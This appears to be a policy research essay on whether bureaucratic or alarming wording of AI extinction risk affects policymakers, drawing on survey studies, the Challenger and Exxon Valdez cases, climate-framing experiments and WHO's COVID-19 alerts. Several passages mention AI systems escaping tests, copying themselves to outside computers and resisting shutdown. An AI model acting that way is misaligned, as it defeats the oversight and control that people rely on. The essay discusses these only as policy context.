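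If policymakers think like most people, leaving out "extinction" weakens a warning less than campaigners fear, provided that the warning still mentions billions of deaths. Most people are horrified by the deaths and barely distinguish between nearly everyone dying and everyone dying. Restoring the word may also help less than campaigners hope unless they add a sentence about the future that would be lost. Campaigners may not see the need for that sentence, because among 28 people devoted to reducing existential risk who ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 considered the step from nearly everyone dying to everyone dying the worse one without any reminder. A memo that mentions only a "serious incident" weakens the warning far more, since it leaves out the deaths too.

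Even people who think human extinction would be terrible do not necessarily make preventing it their top priority. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, and 63 percent agreed. But another 251 Americans, asked to rank eight issues, placed it on average below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The questions and samples differed, so the list may not explain the whole gap. Still, a risk register is also a list, and it encourages officials to compare a danger with many familiar ones instead of considering it alone.

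In the first of those surveys, the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, but thought it would have to reach 30 percent to become the top priority. The invented memo's 1 percent over ten years would seem urgent to few of these people, however the memo was worded.

Coleman and colleagues also gave some participants a 10-to-15-minute lesson in the arithmetic behind a risk matrix, teaching them to estimate the likelihood and size of a harm and multiply the two. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 percent, compared with 12 percent among people who had no lesson. Both groups gave the same priority to preventing it. The lower estimate is surprising because the lesson stressed that unlikely disasters can deserve attention. Examples such as an improbable volcanic eruption may have led people to think of smaller numbers,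 or people may have reasoned more carefully. This result is the closest thing to experimental evidence that an administrative way of thinking, as distinct from administrative vocabulary, makes extinction seem less likely.

### Plans that promise control

A procedure can reassure people even when they understand the danger well. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for surviving nuclear war, evacuating Long Island after a reactor accident and cleaning up huge oil spills. Clarke called them "fantasy documents" because the organisations behind them had almost no experience of doing what the plans promised. The planners typically reasoned from something they knew how to handle, treating a nuclear evacuation as a larger version of a hurricane evacuation and a huge oil spill as a larger version of a small one.

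The oil industry in Alaska had a plan for a spill of 200,000 barrels. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled somewhat more than that in 1989, the equipment arrived late and crews recovered only a small share of the oil. The plan had been more useful for persuading regulators and the public that the industry was in control than for cleaning up a large spill.

When advocates of administrative language compare AI oversight with aviation safety, they use the kind of reasoning Clarke distrusted. Aircraft inspectors know what a sound wing looks like, but nobody has inspected an AI system far more capable than its inspectors, and by Evan Hubinger's account, Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling one. A containment procedure for such a system could pass every audit and still be a fantasy document. Clarke's cases suggest asking whether the organisation has ever carried out its plan, or anything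 close to it in scale. A company has no evidence that its shutdown plan would work until it has practised shutting down a misbehaving model.

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) shows how procedure can change what counts as a warning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to erode them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found erosion. They analysed it, calculated that a margin of safety remained, and accepted the risk through the proper reviews. When later flights brought more damage, they judged it against the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. On 28 January 1986 a joint on Challenger failed in cold weather and seven astronauts died.

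NASA had put the joint in its gravest category, "Criticality 1", which meant that a failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. Hundreds of other parts had the same label, and officials could waive the usual requirements. The worst case was therefore openly stated in the paperwork, and people still got used to it. On the evening before the launch, the engineers who opposed it could not put a number on the effect of cold, and people at NASA expected quantified arguments. An AI researcher with a justified suspicion about a model might have the same difficulty in an office that accepts only threshold breaches as evidence.

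These are case histories of disasters, so neither author could test whether different paperwork would have changed the outcome. NASA had followed the same routines before 24 shuttle flights without losing a crew, and those routines presumably caught many faults that no book describes. Clarke and Vaughan establish that procedure can give skilled, well-meaning people false confidence, but not how often it does so or whether the same people would have been more careful without it.

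### Why an entry in a register may still help

For most risks, the alternative to administrative treatment is that no official has the job of thinking about them. All these criticisms compare administrative treatment with an ideal in which officials keep the full horror in mind. A minister who was badly frightened by a risk in September will be dealing with something else by November, but if the risk has an entry in a register, an owner and a review date, an official will look at it again.

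British practice gives this argument some support. In its response to the Covid-19 inquiry, the UK government (2025) describes central operational plans for each risk it rates catastrophic, with the work divided between the Cabinet Office and the responsible department. Listing a risk also gives officials a score to correct. In 2025 the failure of the water supply had the lowest impact score, 1, but by 2026 they had raised it to 5 after further analysis of the effects on essential services. The same example shows that an official score can be badly wrong. Listing a risk also doesn't guarantee preparation, since pandemic influenza had an entry for years before Covid-19.

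Some campaigners who speak bluntly about AI risk also want it officially recognized. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who works with ControlAI, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that the race between AI companies was a "far more existential risk" than Britain's dependence on foreign models. She said success would include formal recognition of superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security, "with guardrails put in place". She evidently does not expect a bureaucratic listing to make the danger seem less urgent.

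Administrative habits did not stop the British government from reacting to the AI incidents of 2026 either. Five weeks after Narayan's mild statement to Parliament, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) named loss of control as a risk to essential services and announced work on responding to incidents and reporting near misses. In the same document, Narayan told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. Jacob Coxon's warning of extinction came between the two statements, so the change may owe more to alarm than to how officials worded the risk. Officials could also come to discount near-miss reports, as happened with the O-ring reports, if each harmless escape makes the next one easier to accept.

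Officials could fix the matrix fairly easily. The upper limit of each band for deaths is about five times that of the band below. If officials added more bands on the same scale, the accident with 2,000 deaths would still score 5, the death of everyone in Britain would score 11, and the death of everyone on Earth would score 14. It would be simpler to print the estimated number of deaths beside any score of 5.

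It is less certain whether this would change anyone's priorities. In a study of 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues asked some participants how likely the death of a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, and then asked the same about the death of everyone. The median probability these participants required for extinction was 9.5 percent, compared with 20 percent among those who weren't asked about the city. But when they weighed extinction against healthcare, education and other current issues, they didn't give it significantly higher priority than the other participants did.

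## What does climate policy show about technical and alarming language?

In 2008 British MPs debated a climate change law mostly in terms of costs, targets and carbon trading, then passed it almost unanimously. Campaigners have argued ever since about whether such language is too calm. Researchers have tested other ways of describing the problem much more often for climate change than for AI, but nearly always on the public rather than policymakers.

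### Catastrophe in the language of costs

Rebecca Willis's *How do politicians understand and respond to climate change?* (2018) analysed what MPs said in the two main Commons debates on the Climate Change Bill, about 97,000 words. Willis had run climate workshops for parliamentary candidates and wondered what they did with the science afterwards.

The method, corpus analysis, uses software to find patterns that a reader might miss in a large body of text. Willis looked for words that MPs used unusually often or rarely compared with about a million words of ordinary spoken English and with the 50,000-word debate on that year's Budget. Willis also looked for the words that tended to appear near them, and for groups of words with related meanings. The Budget debate is the more useful comparison, because MPs speak differently from other people on any subject.

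MPs used the words "costs" and "benefits" more than twice as often when they discussed the climate as when they discussed the Budget. They said much less about people. Words for relatives and households came up at about one-sixth the rate, with 28 uses in the climate debates and 85 in the Budget debate, which was only about half as long. The most common of these words in the climate debates was "household", which MPs mostly used as a unit of policy.

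MPs debating the bill said almost nothing about sudden catastrophe. Willis searched for "tipping point", "threshold", "abrupt" and "irreversible", and found three relevant mentions. Phil Woolas, the minister presenting the bill, warned of "a real risk" of reaching the point where such change happens. Another MP doubted that there was a tipping point at all. Yet Nicholas Stern's review of climate economics for the government had listed "abrupt and large-scale impacts" among the dangers.

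In *Taming the Climate?*, Willis concludes that MPs "tamed" the climate by presenting it as a manageable problem. They may have had little choice, if the alternative was not to discuss it at all. But Willis calls this an "understandable but flawed strategy", because describing climate change as manageable does not make it so.

The count probably understates how alarmed the MPs sounded, since a speaker can describe a disaster without using any of the four terms. One said that "we will be in deep trouble" if the scientists' worst cases came true, and another mentioned massive migration. The transcripts also can't show why MPs chose their words. When Willis later interviewed politicians, they said that climate action did not fit the norms of their workplace and that voters put very little pressure on them to act. Some worried about seeming like outsiders, much as Carol Cohn did when she used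 ordinary words among nuclear strategists.

### The law that the MPs passed

Although MPs debated it in tame, administrative language, the Climate Change Act set a legally binding target for cutting emissions by 2050, required five-year limits in the meantime, and created an independent committee to monitor progress. Only five MPs voted against it. The government had first proposed a cut of 60 percent from 1990 levels, and Parliament raised this to 80 percent before the bill became law.

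The economic language seems to have helped. Willis cites research by Neil Carter and Michael Jacobs, who found that Stern's case for action persuaded business groups and helped build cross-party support. This is better evidence than any available for an AI law, because Labour ministers deliberately chose the economic framing and their opponents then came to support action.

This is still only one case, and MPs had heard plenty of alarm from other people. Friends of the Earth had been campaigning for a climate law since 2005, and Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006. Worldwide use of the term "climate crisis" surged between 2006 and mid-2008, though much less in Britain, according to *What next for local government climate emergency declarations?* (2021). So an MP who talked about carbon prices in the chamber may have been frightened by alarming language she had heard elsewhere.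 European politicians had likewise heard the extinction statement before they agreed on the AI Act.

The mild language used in 2008 also did not stop Parliament from strengthening the law later. In 2019 it replaced the 80 percent target with net zero, which requires Britain to remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits. The Commons approved the change without a vote.

The consensus behind the Act did not last. Willis notes that it had already weakened by the end of 2009, after a controversy over scientists' leaked emails and the failure of the Copenhagen climate talks. The Act survived 14 years of Conservative-led government, but in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it, largely because of its costs. Reform UK also campaigns against net zero. Voters may therefore decide the Act's future at the next general election, due by August 2029.

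This is the closest real case to the first section's worry that legislators who were never frightened will not defend a law once it becomes unpopular. If MPs justify a law as good value, their successors can plausibly attack it as poor value, and a public that had heard more about collapsing ice sheets might have been more willing to pay. But gas prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and expensive energy would have strained support for the Act however MPs had described the danger. The Act also lasted 17 years before a major party promised to repeal it, which is better than most measures that frightened legislators pass in a hurry.

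### Scientists who avoid drama

MPs are unlikely to mention a worst case that their advisers have left out. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue that climate scientists have a habit of "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and dispassion, so they tend to demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a less alarming one. Sceptics who accuse them of alarmism also push them towards caution.

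The best example is the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body whose probability phrases readers often misinterpret. The panel knew that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than models had indicated, but it had no model it trusted to predict how the ice would flow. Its main estimate, that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, therefore assumed that the flow would stay roughly constant, and the report stated this in its caveats. Soon afterwards, several scientists published higher estimates, some as high as two metres.

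An official planning sea defences who read only the range would have missed the possibility that mattered most, even though nobody had lied or used a euphemism. Blunter language would not have helped, because the estimate itself left out the extra centimetres. People who complain that official reports make a catastrophe sound dull may be blaming the prose for an omission like this one.

Brysse and colleagues also describe how scientists can be criticized for raising an alarm. In February 1992 NASA warned that a severe ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said that it would not issue another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". A comparable hole opened over the Arctic in 2011. Jonathan Shanklin,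 one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and colleagues that scientists' best guesses about future climate were often bleaker than the ones they published.

The evidence for a general bias is weaker than these examples make it seem. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they examined a small share of all climate projections, and that the panel's first report predicted more warming and more sea-level rise than occurred. The temperature projections in the panel's later reports were about right. Several scientists who wrote the 2007 report defended the omission as the best judgement they could make at the time. A forecast can also turn out too low because the climate is complicated, even if the scientists weren't trying to avoid drama.

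Other climate scientists reject the stronger claim that their field badly underestimated the problem. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, Alexis Berg of Harvard says scientists have made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s. Berg was criticising a newspaper article, not Brysse and colleagues, who make a more modest claim. Their argument is most convincing when a report covers an extreme outcome that is hard to model and its authors must all agree.

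Nobody can put a defensible number on the risk of losing control over AI. A committee of experts could therefore write a careful report on AI for ministers, agree on every sentence about fraud and cyberattacks, and mention loss of control only in a caveat.

### Calling it a crisis

Some news organisations and campaigners have tried alarming language instead. *The Guardian* began to prefer "climate emergency" and "climate crisis" in 2019, and researchers have since tested these terms several times, with unusually consistent results.

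In *Upping the ante?*, Feldman and Hart (2021) showed people news stories in the form of tweets, varying whether they used "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency" and whether they covered the effects of climate change, action against it, or both. The choice of term made no difference to fear, hope, support for policies or intended political action (Axios, *What moves the climate communications needle*, 2021), but "emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible. However, news about the effects of climate change increased fear among the 2,333 participants and weakened their belief that action could succeed, according to the New Statesman (2021).

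Unlike most studies of AI warnings, this experiment separated the subject from the vocabulary, and only the subject affected how frightened people were.

Later experiments were larger. In *Should we change the term we use for "climate change"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Kruke, Sinatra and colleagues tested five terms on 5,137 Americans in 2024. "Climate crisis" and "climate emergency" raised neither the sense of urgency nor support for climate policies, according to the researchers' summary, USC Schaeffer Center's *If You Want Americans to Pay Attention to Climate Change* (2024). The plain terms "climate change" and "global warming" did at least as well and sometimes better. In *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action*, Goldwert, Doell and colleagues (2024) draw the conclusion in their title from two experiments with 6,132 people, the first in 63 countries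 and the second in the United States. The Psychologist quotes them as calling a focus on subtle terminology "not an effective use of resources".

Familiarity seems to explain part of this. In the American experiment, people who did not know a term were generally less likely to express concern or support a policy. "Climate justice", the least familiar of the five terms, consistently did worst. If AI terms work in the same way, "irrecoverable control failure" would do badly with the public simply because few people have heard it. But civil servants may find "incident report" more familiar than "superintelligence", so the same finding could favour administrative language for officials and plain language for the public.

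All these experiments may miss the effects of long exposure, because people read a term once or a few times before answering questions, whereas newspapers repeat their chosen words for years. Axios pointed out that long exposure to "crisis" and "emergency" might build support for action or might make some audiences stop paying attention. Legal Planet's *A crisis in climate communications* (2025) argues that the words matter even if they don't prompt anyone to act. That may be true, but effects that take years don't help a campaigner who wants a vote on a bill next month.

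### Technical terms in plain English

Comparing "climate emergency" with "climate change" tests an alarming label against an ordinary one, so it reveals little about jargon. Reinsberg, Wallot and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing administrative language in *How the phrasing of climate change terminology impacts people's understanding*. They gave 285 people sentences containing eight technical terms from the climate panel's publications, either in the original wording or in a plainer version. One original sentence was a warning about "abrupt changes in ocean circulation", and the plainer version added that these changes would be sudden and dramatic.

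People who read the plainer versions generally understood the terms better and were more confident in their understanding, although the plainer wording did not help with every term. But they were no more inclined to behave sustainably.

The second result calls for caution because most participants were students and the researchers asked about personal habits, such as using less disposable tableware. Someone could learn that an ocean current might collapse without seeing any connection to the tableware they use. The sample was also too small to reliably detect an effect below about 0.4 standard deviations, which would be a large effect for a change of wording. But the gain in understanding is useful in itself. An official who misunderstands "irrecoverable control failure" can't give it the right priority, and adding a few plain words after the term would solve that problem with little effort.

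### Promising benefits instead of warning of danger

Some advocates suggest talking less about the danger and more about the advantages of preventing it. *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) tested this in two experiments with a combined 1,664 Americans. Participants read an argument for climate policy based on reducing climate risks, economic benefits, stronger communities or better health. The effects were very weak and inconsistent, even among people who doubted that climate change was serious. Bernauer and McGrath advised policymakers to keep risk as their main argument, since the others cost time and money to promote and had no clear advantage.

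They suspect that one more paragraph made little difference because people had already heard so many competing claims about the climate. A campaigner who tells legislators that AI audits will help the economy would also be making a different argument rather than restating the same warning in administrative language. Still, the result counts against the common assumption that people who dislike hearing about catastrophe are easier to persuade with a more pleasant message.

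### What gloom does

The largest experiment, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), compared 11 ways of encouraging climate action among 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. A control group read a passage from a literary text. Each group had about 5,000 people, enough to detect effects that a smaller study would miss.

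The gloomy message affected each outcome differently. It increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1 percent, more than any other approach. It did not clearly change average support for climate policies, and it reduced support among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate. It also reduced the effort people made to plant trees. In that task, participants could complete up to eight tedious pages of number-checking, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

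The approaches that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so people may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained and five other approaches appeared to increase planting. They treat that analysis as exploratory.

Other approaches did little better at raising support for climate policies. The most effective one, asking people to write a letter for a child to read in the future, raised it by 2.6 percent. Average support was already about 72 percent, which left some room for a larger gain.

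If gloom affects legislators in the same way, a warning of extinction would produce a lot of talk but little drafting of bills. Congress's response to Jacob Coxon's post fits that pattern, but congressional leaders had other reasons for inaction, and a senator who makes a statement commits herself to more than someone who shares a post on social media. The experiment also didn't compare gloomy and technical accounts of the same facts, so a technical account might have done worse on every measure.

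The fall in support among doubters should worry campaigners most. An average can hide it, as it did here, and doubters are often the legislators whose votes campaigners still need.

### Declaring an emergency

Governments have also used alarming language. In 2016 the council of Darebin, in the suburbs of Melbourne, became the first to declare a climate emergency. Hoboken and Berkeley followed in 2018, and many others in 2019. By 2021 nearly 1,500 governments had done so, according to *Transformative Frames for Climate Threat in the Anthropocene*. Few councils took anything resembling emergency powers, although their declarations sound like securitisation.

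It is hard to tell whether climate emergency declarations changed policy, because governments that already cared about the climate were the most likely to make them. *What next for local government climate emergency declarations?* described a gap between rhetoric and action, and noted that little had been written about whether the early declarations worked. McHugh, Lemos and Morrison (2021), in *Risk? Crisis? Emergency?*, reviewed research on how governments behave in crises and found "no simple answer" to whether the emergency framing helps. They think the effect depends on who is responding, because some politicians treat an emergency as a threat and others as an opportunity.

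A researcher can partly allow for prior commitment by comparing changes instead of levels, a method called difference in differences:

effect = (change in places that declared) − (change over the same years in places that did not)

Suppose councils that declared a climate emergency cut their emissions by 12 percent over the next five years, and similar councils that didn't cut theirs by 9 percent. The estimated effect is 3 percentage points. But if the first group had already been cutting emissions faster before the declarations, some or all of those 3 points would have happened anyway. The researcher therefore has to check that emissions in the two groups were falling at similar rates beforehand. Comparing councils where the emergency motion narrowly passed with councils where it narrowly failed would be better still.

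Britain's net zero target shows how easily an emergency declaration can be credited with a policy that had another origin. The House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 1 May 2019, and the target became law eight weeks later. In October 2018, however, ministers had already asked the committee created by the Climate Change Act 2008 for advice on a tougher target, and the committee published its recommendation on 2 May 2019. The declaration may have made the target easier to accept, but the target itself came from a routine process under the 2008 Act that was already under way.

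The Canadian House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 17 June 2019, and the government approved the expansion of an oil pipeline the next day. A legislature could likewise declare an AI emergency and approve a new data centre soon afterwards.

### How far AI resembles the climate

The climate experiments on terminology probably apply only partly to AI. People have been hearing about climate change for decades, and many settled their opinions long ago, so a new label can do little to change them. Opinions about AI are newer, and those of local American officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023 changed considerably in a single year, which rarely happens with opinions about climate. Wording could therefore matter more for AI than for climate, at least until people have heard as much about AI. But humanlike wording made little difference when Hou and colleagues tested it on AI, and by late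 2026 few legislators were hearing about the dangers for the first time.

Party loyalty also limits the comparison between climate and AI. American politicians have been divided over the climate for a generation, and even the negotiators in Paris were slower than other policymakers to adjust their views towards the forecasts they saw. AI has not yet split the parties in the same way. A Democrat and a Republican introduced the kill-switch bill together, and state legislators of both parties gave similar support to required risk assessments. AI in 2026 therefore looks more like British climate policy in 2008 than American climate policy now. If so, a law in economic or administrative language might pass with votes from both parties, and the British experience is a reason to pass it before they take sides.

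Scientists can also check their climate forecasts against a long record. The panel's 2001 report predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but satellites and tide gauges recorded 3.3 millimetres, so the forecast was clearly too low. No instrument measures how close people are to losing control of AI, and losing control would come too late for anyone to correct their forecasts. Incident reports are the nearest substitute. A legislator who dismisses predictions of extinction may still notice if the number of systems that resist shutdown doubles every year, so incident reporting could provide the best grounds for alarm even though it is one of the most administrative measures on offer.

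Visible damage has changed how some scientists talk about the climate. Robert Kopp told Grist that emphasizing tipping points may have been a useful way to rouse people two decades ago, before the effects of warming were plain to see. Floods and fires now do much to rouse them. AI incidents may be starting to have the same effect. In the 2026 focus groups, an account of a real escape persuaded people whom the predictions had not.

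But a flood causes some of the harm that climate scientists warn about, whereas an AI system that escapes from a test and does little harm doesn't show what an extinction would be like. Legislators could take the escape as proof that such escapes are survivable. They would also have less time to correct a law that turned out too weak. Parliament took 11 years to move from the 80 percent target to net zero, and could use that time because the climate was changing slowly enough to measure. An AI law that relies on a fixed capability threshold could be out of date before the first annual report.

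## What did official wording do in the COVID-19 pandemic?

On 30 January 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the new coronavirus outbreak a "public health emergency of international concern", its highest formal alert, but most governments did little. On 11 March it called the outbreak a pandemic, a word with no legal force, and within two weeks most countries had closed their schools.

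COVID-19 is the closest historical case to a test of official wording, because the World Health Organization gave the same governments two descriptions of the same disease. It declared a "public health emergency of international concern" in January 2020 and called the outbreak a "pandemic" in March. The outbreak had also grown enormously by March, so the change in wording may not explain why governments responded differently.

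### Six weeks between two alarms

The term "public health emergency of international concern" comes from the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country. They define it as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. WHO's director-general decides whether to declare one after consulting a committee of experts. The committee was split on 22 and 23 January 2020, but recommended a declaration a week later.

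WHO's member states later asked for an independent review, and the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response published *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021). The panel called February 2020 "a lost month". Only a minority of countries had begun a comprehensive response by then, and many took concerted action only in March, after WHO used the word "pandemic".

The panel gave two reasons for the delay. Most governments did not grasp how serious the threat was or know how to respond, and while the consequences remained uncertain, "wait and see" seemed less burdensome than acting. The panel also noted that many people did not understand that WHO had already issued its highest alert. During February, they increasingly demanded that WHO say "pandemic", a term the regulations did not use or define at the time.

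Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's director-general, called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020. In the speech, which WHO (2020) published, he cited "alarming levels of inaction" alongside the spread and severity of the disease. The next day he told diplomats that his second reason for using the word was that some countries had not responded properly to WHO's frequent warnings, according to excerpts in IMANA's *WHO Declares COVID-19 a Pandemic* (2020). WHO therefore chose the word partly for its effect on governments.

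Tedros also said that calling COVID-19 a pandemic did not change WHO's assessment of the threat or its work, according to a transcript from the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2020). He worried that the word might cause unreasonable fear or persuade people that "the fight is over". The same day, PAHO's director explained that "pandemic" describes where a disease has spread, not how severe it is. Governments that took the word to mean the disease was severe misunderstood it, though their mistake may have saved lives.

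### Was it the word?

The two announcements came at very different stages of the outbreak.

| | 30 January 2020 | 11 March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| WHO's term | Public health emergency of international concern | Pandemic |
| Status of the term | Defined in binding regulations | None |
| Reported cases outside China | 98 | About 37,000 |
| Countries with cases, besides China | 18 | 113 |
| Reported deaths worldwide | 170 | 4,291 |

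Reported cases outside China multiplied by nearly 400 in 41 days, doubling about every five days. At that pace, a government that waits 30 days faces 64 times as many cases. Some of the growth came from wider testing, since in January most countries tested only people with symptoms who had recently been to Wuhan. But the rise in deaths was real, and ministers could see it regardless of what WHO called the outbreak.

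Italy's outbreak is the most obvious alternative explanation. Doctors found a cluster of cases in Lombardy on 21 February, and by 11 March Italy had reported more than 10,000 cases and 600 deaths. European ministers who had regarded the disease as a Chinese problem could now see hospitals filling up in a rich neighbouring country. The Independent Panel lists local cases, reports of spread elsewhere and crowded hospitals, along with the new word, among the things that preceded government action.

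The timing of national decisions also suggests that the word was not decisive. Italy's prime minister announced a nationwide lockdown on 9 March, two days before Tedros's speech, and Britain's announced one on 23 March, twelve days after it. Many governments did close schools in the days after the speech, but they were also copying one another. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions* (2020), a study of the rich countries of the OECD by Abiel Sebhatu and colleagues, found that governments were strongly influenced by how many others in their region had already adopted a measure.

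Every country received the same bureaucratic phrase, so differences in wording cannot explain why South Korea and Britain responded so differently. A few of the countries that moved early had started before the phrase arrived. In its review of 28 countries, the panel found that several of the most successful, especially in East and South-East Asia, built on systems they had created after the SARS epidemic of 2003. Their officials already knew what a new respiratory virus could do and which agency had to respond.

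Still, the January phrase was probably a weak warning. WHO had declared five such emergencies since 2009, including for Zika and polio, and two of them were still in force. A European health minister could have gone through all five without closing a school, and might reasonably have expected the sixth to be similar. The word "pandemic" had its own problem, because critics had accused WHO of exaggerating when it applied the word to swine flu in 2009 and the disease turned out milder than feared.

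The declaration's instructions were also unclear. The expert committee said that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found cases early, isolated and treated patients, traced contacts and promoted social distancing. This was good advice, but no government had to follow it. Even a quick response could differ from what the committee advised. It did not recommend travel restrictions, but the next day President Trump barred most foreigners who had recently been in China from entering the United States.

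The panel thought WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January, eight days earlier than it did, but Clark doubted that the extra time would have helped much. She said that, given how little countries did after the actual declaration, "we might still have ended up in the same place", according to Daily Sabah's *World had chance to prevent COVID-19 disaster, expert panel says*.

### The reports arrived on time

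Advocates of AI incident reporting can take both encouragement and a warning from the first days of the outbreak. On 30 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about an unexplained pneumonia. By the end of the next day, WHO had learned of the outbreak separately from an email from Taiwan's disease control agency, an alert on a public monitoring website, and its own office in China. WHO alerted every government on 5 January.

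Officials knew within days that something was happening. The delays came as they tried to verify it and decide what it meant. The Independent Panel described a fast system, in which doctors, journalists and software share signals of disease, and a slow one, in which officials check those signals against confidentiality rules and thresholds. It called the International Health Regulations "a conservative instrument" that did more to constrain rapid action than to help it.

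WHO's caution about evidence added to the problem. In early January it told governments that the virus might spread between people, but it based its advice on what investigators had established. The panel thought that, given what scientists knew about respiratory infections, WHO could also have told countries to assume the virus was spreading between people until evidence showed otherwise. The climate scientists who left fast ice flow out of their main estimate were similarly cautious. In both cases, experts mentioned the possibility, but officials could easily plan as if they hadn't.

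A regulator who received a report that an AI model had copied itself to outside computers could make the same mistake by waiting for proof that a copy was still running. She could instead require the developer to act as if one were until it could show otherwise. The deadline for the report matters less if nobody has decided beforehand which to do.

### A louder alarm, but not an earlier one

Governments have since changed the official vocabulary. On 1 June 2024 WHO's member states agreed to amend the regulations, and the amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. They added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, a communicable disease must already constitute an emergency of international concern and meet four further conditions:

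- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid and coordinated international action that involves the whole of government and society.

Governments that put the word "pandemic" at the top of the scale probably thought the old phrase was not alarming enough. But this is evidence only of what their negotiators believed, and the negotiators could have drawn the same hasty conclusion from March 2020 as everyone else. The amendments also made many other changes, on subjects such as financing and fair access to medicines, so they were not just a response to the old phrase.

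The negotiators rejected a proposal for an "early action alert", which WHO could have used for events that did not yet amount to an international emergency. They therefore added a level of alert above the international emergency but none below it, although the main failure in 2020 was delay. The "high risk" clauses do allow WHO to declare a pandemic emergency before the worst has happened. But on 30 January 2020, when there were 98 cases outside China, experts might well have disagreed about declaring one, since they had been split over the lower level a week earlier.

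The new level also adds few duties. Under the amended regulations, WHO must help countries obtain vaccines, tests and treatments in either kind of emergency. The separate Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in 2025, is meant to give WHO's declarations further consequences for the countries that join it. Eleven countries rejected the 2024 amendments, including the United States, whose proposals in 2022 had started the process. Seven did so only because their parliaments had to approve the changes first.

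WHO used the two-level scale in May 2026, when Ebola spread in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. In its statement *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, WHO (2026) declared an emergency of international concern but found that the outbreak did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency. Tedros was the first director-general to make such a declaration before convening the expert committee, and he told reporters that the pandemic emergency was the "new and highest classification" (WHO). The procedure can evidently move faster than it did in 2020. But a health minister may now take "emergency of international concern" to mean the lower of two levels, which could make it even easier to ignore.

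The recent history of mpox suggests that the older phrase can work when money follows it. WHO declared mpox an emergency in 2022 and again in 2024. Cullinan (2026) reported in *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'* that after the first declaration, wealthy countries vaccinated people at risk, but the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the centre of the outbreak, had no vaccines. By 2023, cases there were rising and a new variant had appeared. Els Torreele, who wrote the Independent Panel's study of mpox, said that "nobody was really listening until August 2024", when the second declaration brought in resources.

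The two declarations used identical words, so the difference between them must have come from something else, such as the new variant, the growing number of cases or the simultaneous declaration by Africa's own disease control agency. Clark concluded that by the time anyone declares an emergency, it is already too late for many people. That objection is stronger for AI, because an official alert would be useless if it came after people had irreversibly lost control of a system.

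### The reasonable worst case

Before COVID-19, British officials planned for a pandemic with the "reasonable worst-case scenario" that they still use in the national risk register. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (2024) examined how they had used it.

The phrase did not conceal mass death. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, officials told him that an influenza pandemic was the government's highest risk. They put its likelihood at 3 percent in any year and the deaths in the reasonable worst case at 750,000. They could have made it sound more pressing without changing the facts. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of at least one pandemic in ten years is:

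1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

A one-in-four chance over a decade sounds much more urgent than 3 percent a year. But Hancock and his officials had the essential facts.

British officials had planned for the wrong range of diseases. Their assessments contained only two scenarios for a human epidemic. In the 2019 edition, the first was pandemic influenza, which would kill 820,000 people, and the second was a new infectious disease other than influenza, which would kill 200. The second scenario relied on data from the SARS outbreak, and officials assumed that basic contact tracing would contain the disease. Neither scenario covered a new coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza, and COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

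Each scenario was reasonable by itself, and experts across the West agreed that influenza was the greatest threat. The mistake was to treat one scenario as representative of every pandemic. Deirdre Hine had expressed unease about this in her 2010 review of Britain's response to swine flu, noting that people could mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. The phrase is easy to misread. A busy minister who hears "worst case" may assume that nothing worse can happen, and the word "reasonable" discourages the minister from asking whether it could.

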